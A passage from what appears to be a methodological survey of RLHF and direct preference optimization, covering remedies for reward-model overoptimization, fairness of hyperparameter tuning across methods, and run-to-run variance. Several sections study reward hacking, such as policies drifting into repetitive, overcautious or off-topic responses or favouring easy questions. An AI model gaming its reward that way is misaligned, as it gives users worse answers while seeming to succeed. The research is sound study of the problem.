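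After 3,000 steps with noisy labels, the uncertainty-weighted policy's responses had higher gold scores than those of single-model policies in 63% of comparisons. With correct labels, the figure was 60%. It was also 63% after 6,000 steps with noisy labels and reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, so the advantage wasn't confined to very small reward models.

All of these win rates compare final policies, and none of the single-model runs was stopped early. When Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps, quality with the ensembles stayed close to its best, and they concluded that ensembling removes the need for early stopping. This is good evidence that ensembles prevent the decline in quality, but the win rates don't measure how much higher the ensembles' peak is than a single model's.

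The same problem affects the best-of-n results. At n = 12,500, ensembles improved gold reward by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. In best-of-n, stopping early means choosing a smaller n, which might recover some of that difference and would also use less compute.

A fair baseline would need a separate stopping point for each reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Averaging the five results before choosing one stopping point would understate what early stopping can achieve.

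The KL values in this study are also hard to compare with those in other papers, because Coste and colleagues estimated KL for PPO with k2, half the squared log-ratio, which greatly overstates large KL values. If the log-ratios were distributed as in Schulman's example with normal distributions, a plotted value of 150 nats would correspond to a true KL of about 16 nats.

### Importance weights for preference pairs

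DPO learns from fixed preference pairs, which become less representative of the policy's own responses as training continues. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues proposed IS-DPO (*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, 2025), which gives each pair a weight. To calculate it, they divide each response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the reference, then multiply the two ratios. If the policy has made the preferred response half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the weight is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

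The weights are meant to estimate the DPO loss on pairs that the current policy would write, without sampling any. Nguyen and colleagues limit the size of the weights so that a few pairs don't dominate training.

Weighting also slows training, because training tends to make the dataset's responses less probable, which shrinks their weights and weakens later updates. In the summarization experiment, weakly regularized IS-DPO stopped changing at a √KL of about 5.5, which is a KL of about 30 nats. Nguyen and colleagues liken this to early stopping that needs no evaluation data.

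When Llama 3.2 3B was trained for two epochs on pairs labelled by a gold reward model, most of the competing methods reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level. The natural baseline is therefore DPO stopped after about 30–40% of the data.

One result suggests that IS-DPO may do more than slow the policy's movement away from the reference. With stronger regularization (β = 0.1), it moved further from the reference than the other methods and achieved a higher win rate. But DPO with a smaller β would also have moved further. IS-DPO would have to beat DPO at that larger KL to show that its weights raise the frontier.

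Each method was trained for one epoch on Anthropic's dialogue dataset with β = 0.05. GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's responses to the dataset's chosen responses in 74.0% of comparisons, compared with 71.1% for DPO. The standard deviations over three seeds were below 1 point, so seed variation alone probably doesn't explain the gap. These figures come from a full epoch of training, so stopping DPO earlier could still narrow it.

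### Stopping when responses become unusual

Early stopping needs a signal that quality is about to fall. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed one that doesn't require quality ratings during training. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training penalizes the model for keeping information that doesn't help predict preferences.

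Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label responses as hacked if they were repetitive, overcautious or off topic. These responses were usually far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's compressed representation. The distance used is Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the starting model's responses vary in each direction. A response counts as an outlier if fewer than about 1% of the starting model's responses would be expected to be that far away. The proportion of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as hacking began.

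Miao and colleagues used this signal to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B with PPO and an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 judged the stopped run much better than the full run on both general instructions and helpful dialogue. The stopped run also beat the standard remedy, PPO with a KL penalty, even though Miao and colleagues had chosen the best of eight penalty strengths.

The main comparisons for InfoRM itself used full-length runs, so they did not apply the same test. The table gives GPT-4's verdicts for Llama 2 7B trained with InfoRM. The remaining comparisons were ties.

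| Opponent of InfoRM | Helpful dialogue: wins / losses (%) | Harmless dialogue: wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 58.5 / 13.9 | 63.6 / 7.6 |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 44.0 / 17.7 | 49.1 / 16.3 |

InfoRM beats the ensemble by less than it beats a single ordinary reward model, which suggests that the ensemble solved part of the problem. Adding a KL penalty made the ordinary reward model much harder for InfoRM to beat on harmless dialogue, where hacking was more severe, but easier to beat on helpful dialogue.

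A penalty that only slowed optimization would have this effect if the plain run had gone far past its peak on harmless prompts but not on helpful ones. Choosing a single stopping point for the plain run would involve a similar compromise, because the same policy handles both kinds of prompt. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern, but with Mistral and Qwen models the penalty also seemed to help slightly on helpful dialogue.

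### Resetting the reference policy

Reference resets replace the KL penalty's reference with the current policy at regular intervals, so the penalty no longer holds the policy near its starting point. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether resets improve true quality.

With perfect optimization, resetting the reference policy would only weaken the KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β), so making it the new reference and optimizing again applies the same factor again. After i rounds the total factor is e^(i·r/β), the same as for the optimum of a single run with a penalty of β/i. Resets therefore can't raise the ideal frontier for the proxy reward.

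The experiments gave a different result. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to provide labels and evaluate the summaries. When they plotted gold reward against KL from the initial model for Pythia 1B, resets did better than every fixed β they tried, so a weaker penalty doesn't explain the improvement. The table gives win rates over reference summaries, as judged by the gold model.

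| Model | DPO | GRPO with fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets gained between 8 and 16 points with three models and nothing with the fourth. They also require many more training steps.

Ackermann and colleagues think resets help by leading training to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely affect its reward. A good response should keep its high score after a slight change, but one that exploits a quirk of the reward model may lose it. In the Pythia 1B run, the reward rose quickly after each reset and then levelled off. As training continued, the gradient shrank, the reward became less sensitive to parameter changes, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses.

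### Gradient regularization against early-stopped runs

If flat regions are what matters, training can seek them directly through gradient regularization, which penalizes the squared length of the gradient. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly in that direction, and compares the new gradient with the first. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

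Ackermann and colleagues compared this method with unregularized runs on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and also judged the final responses. The figures are win rates over reference responses for Qwen2.5 models.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
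| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization beat the early-stopped plain run by 6, 7.5 and 15 points. This is the most direct evidence among these studies that a remedy can do more than prevent a late decline. Even the ordinary KL penalty gained 4 to 9 points, which is unexpected given Gao and colleagues' result. The two studies used different models, data and algorithms, so the disagreement may reflect the sensitivity to settings that Gao and colleagues warned about.

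The remedies had some advantage because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best regularization strength for each method and model size, while the plain run had no strength to tune. Trying several strengths could account for some of the smaller gaps, but probably not for a 15-point gap.

The size of the benefit also depended on the reward model. The researchers repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline three times, which produced reward models of different accuracy. Gradient regularization had its clearest advantage with the weaker ones, and resets did slightly better with the strongest.

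Another experiment shows how much a collapsed baseline can exaggerate a remedy's benefit. A 1.5B model was trained to solve school mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. The plain run ended at 1.9% accuracy, compared with 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization, which therefore led the plain run by 65.9 points. But the model scored 37.5% before training, and early stopping can always return that starting model, so gradient regularization would lead a plain run stopped at its best checkpoint by at most 30.3 points.

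### A lead that depends on when training stops

A plain run can also get worse when a program, rather than a learned preference model, checks its answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and reported accuracy every 250 steps for five groups of questions. The table shows the simple average of the five groups.

| Steps | No regularization | Gradient regularization | Lead |
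|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.7% | 48.7% | 0 |
| 250 | 55.0% | 55.3% | 0.3 |
| 500 | 55.1% | 55.8% | 0.7 |
| 750 | 53.6% | 56.6% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 54.0% | 56.5% | 2.5 |

After 250 steps, the remedy and the plain run performed almost equally well. The plain run then got worse on the harder questions and recovered slightly at the end, so the remedy's lead was largest at 750 steps. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the policy had concentrated on easy questions, where it could earn reward more readily.

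The regularized model leads the plain run by 2.5 points at their last checkpoints, but by 1.3 points when compared with the plain run's best checkpoint, at 500 steps. So about half of the apparent benefit comes from training the plain run for too long. The remaining 1.3-point lead is small enough that another seed might change it.

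## How much of a reported gain comes from the learning rate and tuning?

The learning rate sets how far each update changes a model's parameters. Suppose a team trains a model twice with the same method and data but doubles the learning rate the second time, which makes √KL grow twice as fast. Suppose also that gold reward in both runs follows method A's curve from the earlier example, d(1 − 0.5 log d), where d is √KL. After n steps, d is n/100 in the slow run and n/50 in the fast run.

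| Steps | KL, slow run | Gold reward, slow run | KL, fast run | Gold reward, fast run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.31 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 500 | 25 | 0.98 | 100 | −1.51 |

The fast run leads until about step 185 and trails after that. Both runs reach the same peak gold reward of 1.36, the fast one at step 136 and the slow one at step 272, and they lie on a single curve when gold reward is plotted against KL. If the fast run were labeled a new method and the slow run a baseline, the new method would look 31% better at step 100 and far worse at step 500.

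In practice, a high learning rate can make updates so erratic that quality is lower at every KL. Researchers therefore search over several values of the learning rate, β and other settings for each method and usually report the best result. That result depends partly on which values they tried.

### Eight methods after a similar search

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned eight direct alignment algorithms in much the same way. For each, they tried at least six values of β and, in most cases, four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

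Two of the eight, ORPO and ASFT, needed changes first. Both score a response by its log-odds, s = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. In their original form they have no β, and they train straight from the base model by adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the fine-tuning into a separate first stage and added β to what remained. With s₁ for the preferred response's score and s₂ for the rejected one's, the new losses are:

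ORPO: −log σ(β(s₁ − s₂))

ASFT: −log σ(βs₁) − log σ(−βs₂)

The separate fine-tuning stage alone changed how ORPO compared with DPO. In a first experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the original ORPO scored 14.8 on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, and DPO scored 23.4. With separate fine-tuning, ORPO scored 24.1.

To measure the effect of β, Gorbatovski and colleagues found the best learning rate with β fixed at 1, which is equivalent to having no β, and then varied β. For Llama 3.2 3B trained to summarize Reddit posts, tuning β raised the win rate over reference summaries by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 points for ASFT. ASFT's best win rate was 87.2%, so its win rate must have been about 44% before β was tuned, compared with 35.6% for the model before preference training. ASFT's best β was 0.001. Its standard range went no lower than 0.05, and Gorbatovski and colleagues tried smaller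 values only to extend the curve of quality against KL.

With the 8B model, tuning β added 8.3 points to ASFT's AlpacaEval score and 3.5 to ORPO's. ORPO's score rose from about 24.8, which was below DPO's, to 28.3, the highest of the eight methods. The table shows each method's results at its best settings.

| Method | Type of loss | Summarization win rate, 3B | AlpacaEval, 3B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
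|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

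Seven of the eight summarization win rates are within 2.4 points of one another. GPT-4o judged 500 summaries per method, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences are too small to rank the seven methods. The 3B model's AlpacaEval scores are also close together.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against KL, with one point for each β at its best learning rate. For the 3B model, no method's curve was clearly above the rest on either task. For the 8B model, the four pairwise methods reached higher win rates, though with overlapping confidence intervals. They estimated KL from responses sampled at a temperature of 0.9 from only the 40 most probable tokens, so the KL values may be slightly off unless the log-probabilities were computed with the same settings.

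### Pairwise and pointwise losses

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss treats each score separately. If the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, then with β = 1, ORPO's pairwise loss is 0.13 and ASFT's pointwise loss is 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, ORPO's loss stays at 0.13, but ASFT's drops to 0.63 even though the model is no better at telling the responses apart.

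Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods spend some of the model's capacity on such shifts. They reason that a small model on a hard task has no capacity for them and a large model on an easy task has plenty, so the gap should appear only in between. They tested this on tiny neural networks that learned to rank pairs of numbers. When both numbers were shifted together for half of the prompts, networks trained with pointwise losses ranked less accurately with three hidden units, but not with more than four. Without the shift, both kinds of loss did equally well at every size.

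At 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks in the table. A permutation test gave p = 0.014, the smallest value it can produce when comparing two groups of four methods. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two such groups, and the test counts how many give a difference at least as large as the real one. If the top four methods are all pairwise, only the real grouping does, so p is 1/70 even if the groups are only a tenth of a point apart.

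The four pairwise methods also beat all four pointwise ones with Mistral 7B. That makes a lucky training run an unlikely explanation, but the two groups could also differ in some way other than the type of loss. In a better test, Gorbatovski and colleagues changed only the type of loss. They used the score from another method, AlphaPO, in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss to train Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. With the 14B model, average accuracy was 31.6% for the pairwise version and 29.2% for the pointwise one. With the 7B model, the two were within a quarter of a percentage point of each other.

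Unequal tuning can't easily explain the pairwise methods' lead at 8B either. The stated search ranges amount to about 67 runs for the four pairwise methods and 112 for the four pointwise ones. SimPO had the smallest search, with seven values of β at a single learning rate, and still finished within a point of the best AlpacaEval score.

The order within the pairwise group is much less certain. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings instead of taking the best one, ORPO fell from first to last of the four pairwise methods, with an average of 25.7. All four still averaged more than the best pointwise method, which averaged 22.8.

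### Best settings at the edge of the search

If the best learning rate is the lowest or highest one tried, a rate outside that range might do better. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' four main experiments, the best rate was the lowest or highest in 22 of the 31 cases where they tried more than one. With the 8B model, DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, while APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest. The true gap between these two groups could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one.

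In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) covered more methods with a coarser search. They compared seventeen algorithms, including PPO, GRPO, online DPO and REINFORCE (a simpler relative of PPO). In more than 3,500 runs, they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue. They tried each algorithm with three learning rates (10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵), three KL penalty weights and, in most cases, three values of a setting specific to that algorithm.

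For at least seven algorithms, including DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, the lowest learning rate was best in all three experiments. Several others did best at 5 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't in the stated grid, so the search was apparently finer for some methods than for others.

The tenfold steps between learning rates are a problem even if the best value lies inside the range. We can estimate how much gain they could miss from the formula Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to PPO, if we assume that √KL at the end of a run is proportional to the learning rate. With tenfold steps, the best rate tried could achieve as little as 54% of the peak gain. With twofold steps, it would achieve at least 94%. One method could therefore look much better than another only because its ideal rate happens to fall on the grid while the other's falls between two points.

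Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts to compare each algorithm's best model with the starting model. On summarization, a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred GRPO's responses 75% of the time. DPO, IPO and REINFORCE with a baseline each won 69%, and PPO won 58%. The standard errors are 3 to 3.5 points, so GRPO's lead over the next three could be chance, but PPO's deficit is harder to attribute to chance. The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a real difference of 10 points would appear as 4.

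Choosing sampling temperature as the third setting to tune may also have hurt PPO's results. The search left out the limit on each update and the number of passes over each batch, which both affect how fast the policy moves. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on one algorithm might give better results than their broad survey.

Spangher and colleagues report the best configuration of each algorithm, not its frontier, so GRPO's policy may simply have moved further from the starting model than PPO's. The best runs tended to combine a low learning rate with a weak KL penalty. The researchers suggest that small updates already limit how far the policy moves, and that adding a strong penalty would limit it too much.

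The learning rate doesn't always matter this much. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a search that used DPO to train a small model to detect paraphrases, with the correct label as the preferred response and the wrong label as the rejected one. Changing the learning rate had little effect, perhaps because the model had already gone through nine epochs of supervised training on the task. The lowest rate was again the best, by a small margin.

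### New methods against borrowed baselines

Researchers have much more reason to tune their own method than to tune its competitors. They often copy baseline scores from an earlier paper, which saves computation but leaves the baselines at the settings used in that paper.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, proposed Selective DPO, which leaves out the half of the preference pairs that are hardest for the model to learn. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 24.9 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.2 for DPO. They tried five learning rates for Selective DPO but took the DPO, IPO and ORPO scores from the SimPO paper, which also supplied the DPO baseline for ε-DPO.

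The next table shows scores from Gao, Li and colleagues beside those from Gorbatovski and colleagues. Both groups used UltraChat for supervised fine-tuning and UltraFeedback for preference training. Their base models are different versions of Llama, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, in the Selective DPO comparison | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned by Gorbatovski and colleagues |
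|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.2 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 26.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 28.2 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 28.3 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 27.7 |

SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 points in the first column and by 0.9 in the second. The gap between the best and worst of the four methods shrinks from 9.8 points to 1.5, and IPO and ORPO move from behind DPO to ahead of it. The change of base model may explain some of this, but it is unlikely to have brought the four methods so close together. Much of the spread in the first column probably comes from tuning and set-up.

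In a further comparison, Gao, Li and colleagues tuned two competitors themselves, trying three learning rates each for SimPO and WPO, another variant of DPO, on Gemma and Qwen models. Selective DPO still had the higher raw win rate, but its length-corrected scores were only about level with those of SimPO and WPO.

The better evidence for leaving out hard examples comes from an experiment that favored the baseline. It trained on the easier pairs alone, using the learning rate that worked best for ordinary DPO. The easier pairs still gave better results with all four base models and both datasets, so extra tuning of the new method can't explain the gain. But training on fewer pairs also means fewer updates, so some of the gain may come from stopping sooner.

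Borrowing settings instead of scores is also risky. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO's best learning rate changed with model size and that good settings for one dataset didn't carry over to another. Software can differ too, so Li (2026) ran every method in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, including 20 variants of DPO, in a single program.

### What counts as an equal tuning budget

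Tuning every method with the same effort is hard because methods have different numbers of settings. DPO has two, β and the learning rate. SimPO has both of these plus γ, its target gap between the two responses' scores. If researchers try every combination of three values per setting, DPO gets 9 runs and SimPO gets 27.

Published searches differ even more. The search ranges in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) include three values of β for DPO and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) uses three values of β for DPO and 15 combinations of β and a new setting, λ, for its proposed N-DPO. Its searches for SimPO and N-SimPO are much closer in size, with 15 and 16 combinations.

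A larger search is more likely to include a good setting, but it also raises the best score by chance. Suppose every setting of two methods is equally good, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of three scores will be 0.85 points above the true value and the best of 24 will be 1.95 points above it, so the method with 24 settings would appear 1.1 points better.

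Picking the best of several configurations can inflate a reported gain more when the test set is small. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares twelve configurations of two new variants, covering three learning rates and two training lengths, with a single DPO run. Its confidence intervals typically extend about 6.5 points on either side of the win rate. If all twelve configurations were exactly as good as DPO and their errors were independent, the best would still win about 55% of comparisons. The paper presents the twelve results as a sensitivity check, not as a way to pick a winner, and warns that its intervals don't account for choosing the best configuration.

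Giving each method the same number of runs would remove most of the advantage from chance, but the runs would cover fewer values of each setting for a method with more settings. With 24 runs, a team could try six values of β at four learning rates for DPO, but only about three values each of β, γ and the learning rate for SimPO. This may put SimPO at a disadvantage, though a developer with a budget of 24 runs would face the same difficulty. *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces SimPO's β and γ with a single setting calculated from the training data, and presents ease of tuning as its main selling point. That benefit would show up in the expected best score after each number of trials, but not in a table of best scores.

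Searches can also be unequal when every method is tuned over the same number of values. In Spangher and colleagues' study, the third setting was a regularization strength for DPO, the number of sampled responses for best-of-n training, and a yes-or-no option for one of the older algorithms, and these are unlikely to matter equally. Methods also shouldn't share a learning rate for the sake of fairness. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, N-DPO used a learning rate about three times as high as DPO's on all three models, so any shared value would have put one of the two methods at a disadvantage.

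*Pre-DPO* (2025) searches in two stages to save computation. With the learning rate fixed, it tests seven values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, then tries four learning rates with each method's two best settings. That makes 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, which is fairly even. But the first stage finds the best β for only one learning rate, and a β it rejects might have been the best at another. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that quality followed a similar pattern in 3B and 8B models when they plotted it against the learning rate divided by β, which suggests that the learning rate and β partly substitute for each other.

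### SimPO and DPO after re-tuning

Other groups that tuned SimPO have not consistently reproduced its reported lead over DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) searched over four learning rates and four pairs of β and γ, and obtained an average benchmark score of 62.4 for SimPO, one point below DPO on the same data and base model. SimPO still gained 5.2 points over the starting model, so the choice between the two methods mattered much less than doing preference training at all.

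In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four sets of preference pairs, each from a different way of generating solutions to mathematics problems. They tried eight combinations of settings for DPO, six for SimPO and three for ORPO. The table gives the best accuracy for each method on two tests, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems).

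| Source of solutions | GSM8K: DPO | GSM8K: SimPO | GSM8K: ORPO | MATH: DPO | MATH: SimPO | MATH: ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 77.6 | 80.7 | 77.6 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 51.2 |
| Tree search | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Several planned approaches | 81.2 | 83.2 | 77.2 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 50.6 |

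Each of the three methods scores highest in at least one comparison. The MATH test has 500 problems and a standard error of about 2 points, so none of the differences between methods within a table row is reliable. Each figure is also the best test score from five epochs, which favours unstable methods. With the tree-search data, SimPO reached 78.0% on GSM8K at its best epoch but averaged 59.7% over all five.

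One of SimPO's gains over DPO looks like more than tuning. With the data from several planned approaches, all six SimPO settings scored at least 82.5% on GSM8K, while the best of DPO's eight scored 81.2%. That best DPO setting used a learning rate inside the tested range, but its β was the lowest tried.

With β fixed at 0.01, raising DPO's learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ increased its accuracy from 77.5% to 81.2%. That gain of 3.7 points is larger than the 2 points by which the best SimPO setting beat the best DPO setting, so the learning rate mattered more than the choice between these methods. ORPO was even more sensitive to the learning rate. Dokmeci and colleagues found that the rate its developers recommended, 8 × 10⁻⁶, badly damaged the model, and they got useful results only after reducing it at least sixteenfold.

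## How much do results change when the same run is repeated?

Many of the comparisons above rest on one run of each method. Two runs that differ only in their random seed may score several points apart. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. The 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured.

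### Where chance enters

In RLHF, chance enters at four stages, and researchers have to repeat a different part of the experiment to measure each one.

| Source of variation | What changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The prompts, responses and raters that end up in the dataset | Collect new pairs and repeat every later stage |
| Reward-model training | The initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the pairs | Train several reward models on the same pairs |
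| Policy training | The order of the prompts and the responses sampled during training | Train several policies against the same reward model |
| Evaluation | The test questions and the responses the policy happens to generate | Test the same policy on new questions or with new samples |

DPO and other direct alignment algorithms skip the second stage.

The error bar on a benchmark score usually estimates how much the score would change with other questions, but not how much it would change if researchers trained the model again. For an accuracy p on N questions, the usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is about 1.4 points for 76% on 1,000 questions. Researchers can calculate it from a single trained model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated their test's sampling error at ±3.4 points and found that variation between training runs was about twice as large. All three runs answered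 the same questions, and the models always chose the most probable next token, so the variation between their scores must have come from training.

If the four sources are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = σ²_data + σ²_reward model + σ²_policy + σ²_evaluation

Suppose the standard deviations are 2, 3, 2 and 1 points. The total is √18, or 4.2 points, but the benchmark's error bar reflects only the 1 point from evaluation. Averaging ten policies lowers the total only to 3.8 points, because all ten share preference data and a reward model.

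Some of this variation cancels when two methods share the same data, reward model and test questions. An easily exploited reward model may harm both methods equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. But it may also harm one more than the other, and researchers can't detect that with only one reward model.

### How much the reward model's seed matters

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their seeds. In best-of-n sampling, some of these models led to overoptimization and at least one did not. Best-of-n involves no policy training, so the reward model's seed alone can determine whether true quality falls.

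The policy's seed seemed to matter less than the reward model. Coste and colleagues saw so little variation between PPO seeds that they used only one for most of their other plots. But even after averaging over three PPO seeds, their uncertainty-weighted ensemble's 63% win rate with noisy labels had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across the five single reward models. A team that trained only one of those five as its baseline could easily have reported 60% or 66%. In best-of-n sampling the standard deviation was only 1.0 point, so PPO may amplify differences between reward models.

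These figures leave out the first source of variation because all five models were trained on the same preference pairs. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline three times with their 1.5B model, which captures more of this variation.

Averages over seeds can also hide rare failures. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) covers training in several rounds and plots gold score and KL separately for each seed. Some runs overoptimized so strongly that the tested methods for starting each new round couldn't recover them. A mild decline in every run can produce the same average as a collapse in a few runs, but the two pose different problems for a developer who plans to train one model.

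### Peak height and peak position

Repeated runs of the same method can differ in their peak quality and in the KL at which they reach it. A developer who measures true quality at many checkpoints of each run cares mainly about peak quality. One who has to choose a stopping point in advance also needs the KL at the peak to be predictable.

The formula Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO, R(d) = d · (α − β log d), illustrates the difference. Suppose two seeds of one method both have α = 1, but the fitted β is 0.4 for one and 0.6 for the other.

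| | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at 7.4 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 (β = 0.4) | 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.63 |
| Seed 2 (β = 0.6) | 3.8 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Average | 11.9 | 1.48 | 1.36 |

Researchers often plot frontiers by averaging the curves from repeated runs at each KL. The average of the two curves here peaks at 7.4 nats with a gold reward of 1.36, which is what a developer would get on average by stopping both runs at the best common KL. Choosing each run's best checkpoint gives 1.48. Averaging curves that peak at different KLs lowers the peak, so a method whose peak KL varies unpredictably between runs looks worse on an averaged plot than in a table of best checkpoints.

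The formula also suggests that the peak's position varies more than its height. When α is 1 and β is near 0.5, raising β by 1% lowers the peak reward by about 1% and the KL at which it occurs by about 4%.

The peak's position is also harder to measure, because the curve is nearly flat there. Gold reward stays within 3% of its maximum from 0.59 to 1.57 times the peak's KL. If measurement errors are around 3%, two identical runs could seem to peak at KLs that differ by a factor of about 2.7.

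Few gold-reward studies separately report either how far the curve shifts along the KL axis between runs or how much its height changes. Coste and colleagues show the standard deviation of the gold score around an average of three PPO seeds. This band combines both kinds of variation, because where the curve is falling steeply, a shift along the KL axis also changes the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues describe the KL at the peak as consistent for a given optimization method, but their evidence comes from policies of different sizes, not from repeated runs.

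### When the spread exceeds the effect

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They compared a reward based only on whether the decision was correct with one that added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. To measure that dependence, they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler and counted how many decisions changed, then subtracted the number that changed when they instead cut the reasoning off halfway. The table gives the results as proportions of all decisions.

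| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Correctness plus bonus | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

The two means differ by 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054. Results with the first reward span 0.18. Yet all six results, including the negative one, were statistically significant when Mendi and Bent tested them across individual examples. If another team had trained one model with each reward, it could have got any of nine pairs of results. The bonus leads in six pairs, correctness alone leads in two, and one is a tie.

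Mendi and Bent conclude that the experimental unit is the training run, not the test example. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with random rewards, also treats the run as the unit. It compares up to 32 seeds and averages each run's checkpoints before testing for a difference, because checkpoints from one run aren't independent repeats.

Standard deviations can also be misleading when most runs succeed and a few fail. Two of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs scored about 76, while the third scored about 8 points lower. The third run left out the requested final answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. If a third of all runs fail this way, which is a very rough estimate from three runs, comparing one run each of two identical methods would show a gap of about 8 points four times out of nine. Other measures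 hardly changed with the seed (all three models kept their reasoning in Greek, for example), so researchers need to estimate the spread separately for each measure they report.

### When the ordering holds on every seed

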